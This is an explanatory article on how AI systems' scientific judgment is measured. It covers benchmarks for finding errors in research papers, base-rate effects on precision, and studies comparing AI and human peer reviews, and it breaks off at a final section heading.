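# Scientific judgment in AI systems: error detection, experimental design and the choice of problems

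## What scientific judgment consists of and how it is measured

Scientific judgment in research means deciding what to believe and what to do next. It includes deciding whether a paper is sound, which experiment would settle a question, what a surprising result means and which problem is worth the effort. Execution is the work that follows from those decisions, such as writing code, running an analysis or growing cells. AI systems now do a good deal of the execution in some fields, above all in AI research, and a growing number of tests measure these systems' scientific judgment.

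Most of these systems are language models, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, which are trained on text and can answer questions and write. A language model is a neural network, a large stack of simple mathematical operations. In training, the network repeatedly receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and gradually gets better at supplying the word, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains. Developers then often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of work by the evaluation nonprofit METR, reinforcement learning drove the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing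 a new research direction, and this is a large part of why people suspect that judgment will lag.

A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can search, write code, run experiments and read the results.

### Judgment and execution in one small study

Take an invented case. A plant biologist notices that the tomato seedlings nearest a greenhouse fan have thicker stems than the others. Botanists have long known that wind and touch make many plants shorter and stouter, so the bare effect is no news. But how little wind is enough? If ten minutes a day did the work of a fan that runs around the clock, growers would save electricity. Between that thought and a finished paper the biologist has to decide:

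- whether the question deserves two months that could go to something else
- whether somebody has already answered it, perhaps in other words or for another crop
- which earlier papers to trust, given that one of them rests on eight plants
- what result to expect, and how much evidence it would take to abandon that expectation
- how to arrange the trays: the fan stands by the window, so a seedling's place on the bench sets both its wind and its light, which makes place a confounder (a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the effect)
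- how many seedlings to grow, so that a real difference has a good chance of showing up
- whether the measurements support the claim, and how firmly to state it
- what to make of one tray that got no wind at all and still grew stems as thick as the windiest ones

The odd tray may be the result of a mistake, such as two swapped labels. It may also be a small discovery about touch, because the tray stood beside the aisle, where the sleeves of people walking past brushed the plants. The data file looks the same either way. The biologist has to decide whether the tray is worth another week and which quick check would distinguish the two explanations.

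Everything else is execution, such as filling trays, setting timers, measuring stems and fitting a statistical model. A competent assistant could do all of it from written instructions, and someone else could check afterwards that the assistant had followed them. The boundary is not perfectly clean, because routine work sometimes requires small judgments, such as what to do about a seedling that died in week two.

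AI companies divide their own work in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People at the company still set the priorities, choose which ideas and findings deserve more work, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

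That division of labour need not match a difference in ability. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from November, which show that its agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations in which a model learns, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. Watching a run for signs of trouble takes some judgment, while writing inference code is mostly execution, so these figures don't fit the simple view that models execute well and judge badly.

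### Counting hits and false alarms

In many tests of judgment, a model searches a set of papers and flags possible errors. Recall is the share of real errors that the model flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A flag on something sound is a false positive. A model can achieve perfect recall by flagging every paper, or perfect precision by flagging only one blatant error, so the two measures need to be considered together.

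Precision also depends on the base rate, meaning how common errors are among the papers examined. Imagine a checker that catches 80% of flawed papers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Give it 1,000 papers, half of them flawed, and it raises 400 true alarms and 50 false ones, for a precision of 89%. Now give it 1,000 papers of which only 50 are flawed. It raises 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, and precision drops to 30%, although the checker is exactly the same. In general, with recall r, a false-alarm rate f among sound papers, and base rate b:

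precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

A test set with equal numbers of flawed and sound papers is convenient to build. If serious flaws are much rarer among the papers an editor receives, the checker's precision will be much lower on those papers than on the test set.

Contamination, the presence of test answers in a model's training data, can invalidate any of these numbers. A model that has trained on a paper's retraction notice can label the paper unsound without detecting anything wrong in it. Testers can guard against this by choosing papers published after the developer collected the training data, or by keeping the test private. A research agent with web access can also look up the answer during the test.

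### Where the reference answers come from

All of these measures require a ground truth, the reference answer against which a tester scores a judgment. This is easy to establish for a sum or a proof, but for scientific judgment testers commonly use five substitutes, and a good score means something different with each.

The most controlled method is to plant errors. A tester takes a paper that appears sound, changes one thing in it (for example, the seedling study's 60 plants become 600 in the methods section) and records whether the model finds the change. Recall is easy to compute because the tester knows what is wrong and where, and the tester can also control how subtle the errors are. Precision is harder to measure reliably, because the original paper may contain mistakes that nobody had noticed, and the tester may count a model's correct finding as a false alarm. Planted errors can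 also be too easy to find, because an altered number often contradicts the text around it, whereas an author who makes a real mistake tends to write the rest of the paper to fit it.

Published corrections and retractions record errors that real scientists made and that mattered enough for someone to act, but they cover only the errors that came to light. A paper without a correction may just have had few careful readers, so it is a poor choice for an error-free example. Some retractions also rest on facts that no reader could get from the text, such as a missing ethics approval or raw data that the authors could not produce. A model that misses those has not shown bad judgment. Old retractions are likely to contaminate a test, because the model may have read about them in training.

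Scoring predictions against later experimental results avoids relying on anyone's opinion. The tester asks for a prediction, and someone then runs the experiment. If the result already exists but is unpublished, the tester can score the prediction at once. A sensible prediction can turn out wrong by chance and a foolish one right, so a fair test needs many predictions. A deeper difficulty is that experiments nobody ran have no results, which makes it hard to say whether a scientist or a model picked the *best* experiment available. Results can also take a long time to arrive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson have discussed how the verdict on a conceptual breakthrough can take a century.

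Citations are plentiful and easy to collect, and they accumulate within a few years. But they measure attention, which can come from good work or from a famous author, a large field, a fashionable method or an error that many people want to refute. A model that predicts citations well may have learned to recognise important ideas or to recognise popular topics, and we can't tell which from citation counts alone.

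The remaining option is to ask experts. For a question such as which of two proposals is more promising, an expert's preference may be the only reference answer available this year. It is also the kind most open to dispute, because experts disagree with one another and can share a blind spot. People disagree even about what counts as good taste in research.

### How far experts agree

Disagreement among experts affects how a score should be interpreted. For example, a test might consist of pairs of research proposals, with a reference label for the better one in each pair. If experts who have not seen the labels match them 77% of the time, a model that scores 75% is nearly as good as an expert by this measure, even though it is well short of 100%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model is 25 points above guessing and the experts are 27 points above it.

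To see what a figure like 77% could mean, suppose that each label comes from a single expert, that every expert picks the truly better proposal with probability p, and that experts make mistakes independently. An expert then matches a label when both people are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 77% when p is about 87%, so about 13% of the labels are wrong and a flawless judge would match only about 87% of them. The model that scored 75% would be picking the truly better proposal about 84% of the time, provided its mistakes are also independent of the labellers'. A model could score 95% only by reproducing the labellers' mistakes, so a score that high should make a tester suspicious.

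The weak assumption here is that experts' errors are independent. Experts who trained in the same field and read the same journals probably make many of the same mistakes, which raises their agreement without making them more accurate. Human agreement therefore limits how much skill such a test can detect, but it does not show that the experts have much skill.

### Two expectations about judgment

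In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. They say most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, so fast progress on those evaluations is weak evidence about the rest of research. Their evidence comes from CRUX, a series of open-ended evaluations. Frontier agents produced research papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected".

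That result is evidence of a gap, but not yet of a *growing* one. Showing growth would require the same test on successive generations of models, and the group plans to repeat its evaluations to do this. The rejection of a whole paper also doesn't show whether the poor judgment was in the choice of question, the design or the interpretation of the results.

METR has some evidence on how models' judgment has changed over time. Its best-known work, the "time horizon" plot, tracks the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. In the original plot, that length doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that rely on judgment for the November 2026 update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models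 scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The bar is apparently lower than usefulness, but models have visibly improved within a year on a task that computers cannot mark.

The rival expectation is that judgment will improve as other skills have, perhaps with a delay. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes an indirect route to this. He starts with an AI system that solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry", and replies that AI solved the problem without this ability. Patel argues that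 AI research depends on the ability even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, and a long list of settled conjectures is worth little without it, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. Systems that excel only at well-scoped problems could therefore speed up AI research enormously, and he expects the resulting models to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. On this account, the acceleration can start without good judgment and eventually produces it.

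The term "well-scoped" implies that someone has already done the scoping. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses an objection from Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work lies in defining a metric that a system can't game, and that Patel passes over this work. Patel replies that AI research already has such metrics, such as how well a model predicts text held back from its training and how fast it masters a video game it has never played. Improvements found on a narrow measure also tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers built the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to beat the state of the art in translation, and it later worked for general text and for images. This is a fairly good answer for AI research, but it is less useful to the biologist with the odd tray, who has no comparable metric to improve and would have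 to wait for the more general models that Patel predicts.

Others expect judgment itself to improve. A forum comment titled *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* suggests that further AI research could double research taste (judgment about which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing) and then double it again, well past human level. With better taste, a researcher needs fewer experiments to make the same progress, and in the limit could infer the next design from experiments already done. However, the scenario assumes an automated researcher that already matches the top human experts, so it gives no reason to think that models will reach that level.

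Scores on expert-judged tasks should fall further behind scores on checkable ones with each new generation of models if Kapoor and colleagues are right, and catch up within a few years if Patel is right. But Matt Putz, who worked on the METR update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

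## Finding errors in research papers

Error detection is one of the easier parts of scientific judgment to test because experts can usually agree on whether a formula is wrong, even when they disagree about the paper's value.

### Which errors matter

An error matters when correcting it leaves one of the paper's claims unsupported. Suppose the tomato study compares windy trays beside the window with still trays in the shade, and reports that wind thickens stems. This error matters because light could account for the whole difference. Testing only one tomato variety is a weakness, but the claim about that variety stands. If the paper states that it tested one variety, the weakness is a disclosed limitation, and it becomes an error only if the conclusion is about tomatoes in general. Whether growers should care about stem thickness at all is a matter of opinion.

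In mathematics a proof can be wrong while the theorem is true. Castillo-Ramirez co-wrote a paper in 2023 and later asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check it (*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, 2026). The model found a real mistake in the proof of one theorem and added that the theorem still seems to hold. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 unsolved problems. It withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer count 14 other proofs that needed repairs and call such repairs normal in frontier mathematics (*On mass-produced math*, 2026).

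### Errors that authors admitted

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (May 2025) introduced SPOT, a test that uses real mistakes from research papers. They started with withdrawn papers and with PubPeer, a website where readers post criticisms of published work. They kept a paper only if its authors had acknowledged the mistake and a reader could see it in the paper. They also dropped papers from before 2024 to limit contamination. Of about 27,000 candidates, 83 papers remained, with 91 errors between them. Of those errors, 59 had led to a published correction and 32 to a retraction.

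Each model received the text and figures of a whole paper and had to list every error with its location. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on recall with 10.1%, and several models scored close to zero.

These figures imply that o3 reported roughly 315 errors, almost four per paper, and that about 19 of them were among the 91 on Son and colleagues' list. Son and colleagues counted every other report as false, so with that many reports o3's precision could not have exceeded 29% even if it had found all 91. They then asked experts to check the reports counted as false in mathematics and materials science papers. The experts found one real mistake, a wrong unit that made a material's surface area 10,000 times too small.

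The false alarms in those papers were the kind a student might raise. In one materials paper, o3 reported a contradiction between the optimal acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M and the 0.2 M acid used in every synthesis. The lower figure was the concentration in the final mixture and the higher one was the concentration before mixing, but the paper left out the step between them. In a mathematics paper with a gap in its core arguments, both o3 and Gemini objected only to Section 3, the one part the gap did not affect.

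Results also depended heavily on the kind of error. With four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before it answers, found 44.4% of the duplicated figures and almost none of the mathematical errors. Across all types, o3's chance of finding a given error rose from 18.4% with one attempt to 37.8% with four, so a single attempt that finds no errors is weak evidence that a paper is sound.

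*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* also uses withdrawn papers, to test models from May and June 2025. o3 again did best. The paper proposes using models to check quality rather than to write full reviews.

### Planted errors

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, November 2025) is much larger. Xi and colleagues took 623 papers from a leading machine-learning conference and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro list each paper's main claims. For each claim, the model then rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held. To remove easy cases, Xi and colleagues discarded any error that the same model could find when it searched the altered paper. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's survived the filters. The finished test has 713 errors, each in its own altered copy of a paper.

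Each of the five models could return up to ten suspicious passages, with the most serious first. GPT-5 performed best, and at least one of its passages matched the planted error in 39.1% of cases. A match appeared among its top three passages in only 19.2% of cases, and its first passage matched in 9.0%. Part of GPT-5's lead came from returning more passages, typically nine compared with Gemini's four.

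Xi and colleagues let the models edit several passages for each planted error, because an error that was inconsistent with the surrounding text would be too easy to find. The researchers who checked a sample found no such inconsistencies, and judged 90% of the errors planted by Gemini and 97% of those planted by GPT-5 to be genuine errors.

Planted errors can also be too hard to find. A strong model had already searched for the FLAWS errors and missed them, whereas real papers contain many careless slips that nobody has looked for. But colleagues or referees who read a paper may also have searched for its natural errors and missed them.

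Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested on both benchmarks, which allows a rough comparison. It found 13.6% of the errors that GPT-5 had planted in FLAWS and 13.7% of the natural errors in SPOT that a reader could detect without the figures. The fields and scoring rules differ, so the close match is partly luck, but it gives no sign that the planted errors were much easier to find than the natural ones.

### An audit of published AI papers

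*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, December 2025) ran a checker on 2,500 published AI papers. One copy of GPT-5 looked for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text, and a second copy removed the reports it judged to be false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. At NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The average also rose when the checker saw only the first ten pages of each paper, so longer appendices don't explain the whole trend.

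The researchers examined 316 alarms from 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. To estimate recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of the mistakes. Many of its false alarms came from converting PDFs to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square-root sign, and the checker reported the mangled formula as an error.

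Much of the gap between the 83.2% precision here and the 6.1% on SPOT comes from what counted as a correct alarm, although GPT-5 is also a newer model than o3 and the second pass presumably helped. Bianchi and colleagues accepted any real mistake, even a reference to the wrong equation, while Son and colleagues accepted only the errors on their list. If a checker found four real slips in a paper but missed the error that invalidates it, its precision on that paper would be 100% under the audit's standard and zero under SPOT's.

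Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. A mistake counted as substantive if it could change some of the results, alter their interpretation or seriously confuse a typical reader, which is a looser standard than undermining a claim. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker labelled 76 as substantive and the human reviewers 86, with 62 in common. The reviewers also disagreed among themselves. The checker, which cost less than 50 cents per paper, flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue, but Bianchi and colleagues advise caution about these counts. Some mistakes were clearly serious, such as a faulty step in a paper on optimal control that invalidated three of its four main theoretical results.

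### Penalties for false alarms

Two tests from 2026 penalise false alarms directly. *Not Search, but Scan* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, ScholScan, which has 1,800 questions about 715 papers. It covers nine kinds of error, from badly defined research questions to citations that don't support the text. A question may specify the kind of problem to look for, but not the problem itself.

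A model earns points for detecting the error, citing the right evidence and reasoning correctly, and loses points for flagging unrelated issues. Under the scoring formula, flagging two unrelated issues cuts a score by 19%, three by 56% and four by 85%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working on extracted text, had the highest average score, at 30.3 out of 100. It scored 56.6 on data handling and 44.3 on sampling, but 10.3 on computation and formulas. The test appeared in 2026, but the strongest models tested date from 2025.

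*SciReview*, another 2026 test, tested newer models. In each task, a domain expert inserted a few natural-looking conceptual errors into an expert-written research text. The testers then used several frontier models to sort the errors by difficulty. GPT-5.4 had the highest average recall, 62%. When a single false positive disqualified the whole run, its score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%.

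If false alarms were unrelated to how many errors a model found, a rough estimate is that about one in six GPT-5.4 runs (10/62) and at least seven in ten Gemini runs (45/62) had no false alarms. The Gemini figure is a minimum because its recall before the penalty was at most 62%. An author checking a draft can dismiss a false alarm in a minute and may want GPT-5.4's longer list, but an editor screening thousands of submissions has good reason to prefer Gemini. Experts rated Gemini's reviews highest for overall quality.

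Each of these scores reflects the models available when it was measured. The scores of 21% for o3, 39% for GPT-5 and 62% for GPT-5.4 do not form a trend, because each comes from a different set of errors with a different scoring rule.

### The search for counterexamples

By August 2026 AI agents were finding faults in decades-old papers, as reported in Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026). In October, the mathematics evaluation project MathArena published a systematic search of recent papers. Its researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on the preprint server arXiv and look for an explicit counterexample to each, meaning a specific case in which the theorem fails. They then had every counterexample verified and graded by severity. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by the study's co-author Tim Gehrunger,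 gives the results:

| Worst finding in the paper | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: the intent is clear but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |

The last figure is based on only two papers with major errors. If the true rate had stayed at 6%, a sample of 137 papers would contain two or fewer about 1% of the time, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the fall, but its size is much less certain. The rise in papers with no counterexample, from 36% to 61%, is firmer evidence of a change because it involves far more papers.

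Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already run an AI check and fixed the errors it found. Colleagues have told him they do this before posting. But he adds that models may be worse at spotting errors in an argument that AI partly wrote, and more than a quarter of papers in the later period acknowledged AI use.

New papers are more reliable if authors are fixing their mistakes, but they may be no better than before if AI-written errors are harder for AI to detect, in which case the checker has become less informative. Both effects could also occur together. An author who screens a draft with a model similar to GPT-6.1 Sol removes the errors that such models can find and leaves the ones they can't, so a second search of the same kind would make the paper look cleaner than it is. Human referees could help distinguish between these explanations by searching a sample of the newer papers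 for major errors without AI.

The error rates for the earlier papers would not surprise an experienced referee. The cryptographer Bernstein's list of writings about flawed proofs includes a count by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who went through 51 reviews that the mathematician George Bergman had written for a reviewing journal. Lamport judged that exactly a third of the papers contained an error that Bergman had found. GPT-6.1 Sol found minor or major errors in 36% of the earlier papers. The comparison is loose because Bergman also caught bad steps in proofs of true theorems, which have no counterexamples.

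### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a journal receives 100 papers and six of them have a major error, as in the earlier MathArena group. Its checker finds 60% of the flawed papers and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It will then raise, on average:

- 3.6 true alarms (60% of 6)
- 9.4 false alarms (10% of 94)

Only 3.6 of the 13 alarms, or about 28%, are correct, and the 87 papers without an alarm still include 2.4 with a major error. Bianchi and colleagues measured the 60% recall on planted mistakes of every size, and the 10% false-alarm rate is an assumption, so this example is an illustration and not a forecast for any real checker.

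Raising recall improves precision less than cutting false alarms does. A checker that caught all six flawed papers but kept the 10% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 39%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1%, with recall still at 60%, would raise precision to 79%. If the share of papers with major errors has fallen to 1.5%, the original checker's precision drops to about 8%.

Even a checker that is rarely wrong about individual claims can wrongly flag many papers, because false alarms accumulate over a paper. If it examines 20 claims per paper and wrongly flags 0.5% of correct ones, it will flag about 10% of papers without errors.

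Measuring a false-alarm rate requires papers that are known to be sound, and those are hard to make. In *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work*, Ozaki (2026) wrote a manuscript with 40 violations of a journal's submission rules, then corrected them all to create a clean copy. Verification still turned up a violation in the clean copy, a figure cited out of order.

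### Claims that one case can refute

The harm done by false alarms depends on how much work it takes to check them. Thirteen false alarms are a small nuisance if each takes five minutes to check, but a serious burden if each takes an expert a week.

Mathematics has an advantage here. A theorem usually makes a claim about every case, so one failing case refutes it, and a reader can check that case without following the proof. One theorem that Bianchi and colleagues examined concerned neural networks that turn a graph (a set of linked points, each carrying a number) into a summary. According to the theorem, different graphs always get different summaries under certain conditions. GPT-5 flagged a bad step in the proof, and a human reviewer then built a counterexample:

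1. Take two graphs, each with two unlinked points. The first graph carries the numbers 0 and 2, and the second carries 1 and 3.
2. Let the network swap 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The conditions of the theorem allow this.
3. The summary pools the original numbers and the swapped ones. For the first graph these are 0 and 2, then 1 and 3. For the second they are 1 and 3, then 0 and 2.
4. Both summaries contain 0, 1, 2 and 3, so two different graphs have the same summary and the theorem is false.

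Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and all of the mistakes were real. Castillo-Ramirez reports that verifying a concrete counterexample took a few minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. The sample is small, and nobody knows what the AI missed in the other papers. Failing to find a counterexample also proves little, since the theorem may still be false, or it may be true but have a broken proof.

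Claims that a reader can recompute are also easier to check. A sample size that doesn't match the sum of its groups is wrong in any field, and a research agent can rerun the code behind a result. Some of these checks don't need a language model. In Ozaki's test, a short program that used text patterns and arithmetic found 31 of 40 violations of submission rules in a fraction of a second. The best downloadable model found 36, and the two together found all 40. Few such violations undermine a paper's claims, but this kind of program handles routine checks quickly and repeatably.

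The checker still has to read the formula correctly, which may partly explain why Gemini scored so badly on computation in ScholScan. Converting papers to text loses much of the content of equations and tables. GPT-5's computation score rose from 4.7 to 13.8 when the model received page images, although Gemini's fell.

Many errors in experimental science can't be confirmed by redoing a paper's calculations. One ScholScan paper reported bone formation rates using a dye that marks new bone, given in two doses only a day apart. According to the reference answer, a one-day interval can't give a valid measurement. Confirming this error takes someone who knows how quickly bone grows and how precisely the dye shows that growth.

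## Reviewing whole manuscripts

A referee reviewing a manuscript has up to four jobs: pointing out faults, advising the authors on improvements, scoring the paper and recommending a decision, usually to accept, revise or reject. Skill at one of these jobs doesn't guarantee skill at the others. A referee of the tomato study might notice that the fan stands beside the window, suggest rotating the trays, and still score the paper too high because it is well written. The comments would be just as useful to the author, but an editor choosing 100 papers from 500 submissions needs scores that rank them correctly.

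Two studies from late 2026 seem to disagree about how well language models review whole manuscripts. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) report that AI reviews beat those of paid experts in nearly every comparison. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues (2026) report that a panel of eight models is worth at most three human reviewers. King and Worthington mainly measured advice to authors, while Wei and colleagues measured scores and how many of the human reviewers' criticisms the models also raised.

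### Advice to authors

King and Worthington took their human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that sends draft papers to outside experts before the authors submit them to a journal. The service pays its reviewers well and asks them to read the whole anonymised manuscript and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive comments. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review high or very high. The study covers all 124 eligible papers from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 human reviews (ten papers had two).

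Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper twice. The first time, it received the manuscript and the same guidelines as the human experts, with no tools. The second time, it had a prompt written for the task and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. King and Worthington wrote that prompt before any judging and did not include the judging criteria in it.

GPT-5.5 then compared each AI review with the human review of the same paper, both overall and in up to seven areas such as methods, framing and sources. In each of these comparisons, it ranked the AI review higher in 87% to 100% of pairs. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that three former journal editors also judged ten randomly chosen pairs without knowing which review was which, and preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of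 the human rate and cited no fabricated sources.

An AI judge may simply like AI prose, and King and Worthington took several precautions against this:

- The judge came from a different company than the reviewer, so no model graded its own developer's work.
- The judge saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if the judge preferred it both times.
- King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and also compared only reviews of similar length. The AI reviews kept their lead both times.
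- They checked the claims in each review against the manuscript, because a fluent review can be generic or wrong.
- They repeated the overall comparison with the manuscript in front of the judge. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, the AI review still won at least 132 of 134 pairs.

These precautions deal well with style, length and order, but less well with blind spots that the reviewer and the judge share. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models and found that larger, more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when they come from different companies. If Claude and the judge, GPT-5.5, both overlook the window in the tomato study, Claude's review won't be marked down for it. The three former editors are the best check on this, but they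 all saw the same ten pairs, which provides less information than opinions on 30 different pairs would.

Erz (2026) makes further criticisms in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. A language model produced the dimensions on which the AI judge compared the reviews, and nobody checked them against dimensions written by people. The editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. Erz also says that nearly all the papers were quantitative, although King and Worthington describe a range that includes mathematical modelling and purely qualitative work. Erz still considers language models excellent reviewers and has them review drafts before colleagues do.

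King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. A short review whose only point is that light could explain the whole result will do more for the paper than a well-organised list of 20 sound suggestions, though a judge may reasonably prefer the list. The study also left open what would happen if science as a whole switched to AI reviewing, and how well the AI reviews would help an editor decide what to publish.

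### Earlier comparisons and a large deployment

Other comparisons with human reviewers have given more mixed results. King and Worthington cite two from medical journals. On 119 *BMJ Open* articles, Rajakumar and colleagues found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who or what had written each review. The editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human reviews on five of seven criteria. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the studies used different measures and an editor can prefer a clear review that covers less.

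In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed individual points from reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. AI reviewers made more incorrect points than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, but their correct points were more often significant and well supported by evidence. King and Worthington found that AI made fewer incorrect claims than human reviewers. They used a newer model, tested it on papers from a different mix of fields, and compared it with whichever expert had reviewed the paper rather than the best of several. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

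The largest real-world trial took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference that reviewed papers from August to November 2025. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). All 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system assessed each paper in five stages, covering story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

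The organisers surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses, each about a single review. Respondents rated AI reviews above human reviews on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the largest lead was 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors, followed by 0.61 for raising points the respondent had not considered. Respondents rated AI reviews worse than human ones for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

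Everyone knew which reviews came from the AI, and answering was voluntary, so enthusiasts and critics may both have been more likely to respond. Authors were more favourable than committee members, whose answers were more balanced. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

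The complaint about minor issues fits a difference in where human and AI reviewers find fault. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that human reviewers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, drew more of their criticisms from the first five pages of papers. AI reviewers' criticisms were most frequent well into the appendix and continued past page 30, where human reviewers raised almost nothing. Human reviewers probably miss real errors there, but a paper's main claims are usually near the front, and a long list of appendix problems can make the one objection that matters easy to overlook.

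### What a score has to do

Human scores are the usual standard for judging AI scores, but they are a weak one. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) includes an analysis of reviews from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Given two papers, independent reviewers put them in the same order 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. True agreement is somewhat higher, because different people usually scored the two papers and one reviewer may have been harsher. If reviewers err independently, 61% agreement means that each picks the better paper about 73% of the time.

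*Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) points out that a model's scores can match human scores on average, on individual papers, or in how they rank the papers. A model that gave every submission a 5 could match the human average exactly, but its scores would not help an editor choose between papers.

Some models rate almost every paper highly. Six AI reviewers scored the same 150 papers for *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), and three of them rated 96% to 99% of the papers a weak accept or better. For comparison, ICLR accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions in 2026. An editor could correct for uniform generosity by setting a higher threshold, but the six reviewers also ranked the papers differently. Rank correlations between pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, where 1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones.

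*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares AI and human scores on 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The correlation was 0.49 between the scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.14 between those of two human reviewers, and only 0.15 between those of a model and a human. If the models' agreement reflected only the same quality that human reviewers perceive, the correlation between a model and a human should have been about 0.26 (the square root of 0.49 × 0.14). The models' scores therefore seem to depend partly on something that human scores don't, although with 60 papers the gap could be partly chance.

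Even the same model doesn't always give a paper the same score. In October 2026, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that GPT-6-Sol, the steadiest model, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. The figure in the title is therefore the share of papers whose scores did not drift. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna gave identical scores for just over 30% of papers. Depending on the model, the ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

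Voss argues that a reviewer who gives a paper 6 one week and 7 the next "has failed at the most basic task". That seems too harsh when human reviewers barely agree on which of two papers is better. Random variation in a model's scores is also easy to reduce, since a conference can average the scores from ten runs. An error that appears in all ten runs is more serious, because averaging won't remove it.

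### Why eight models are worth fewer than three people

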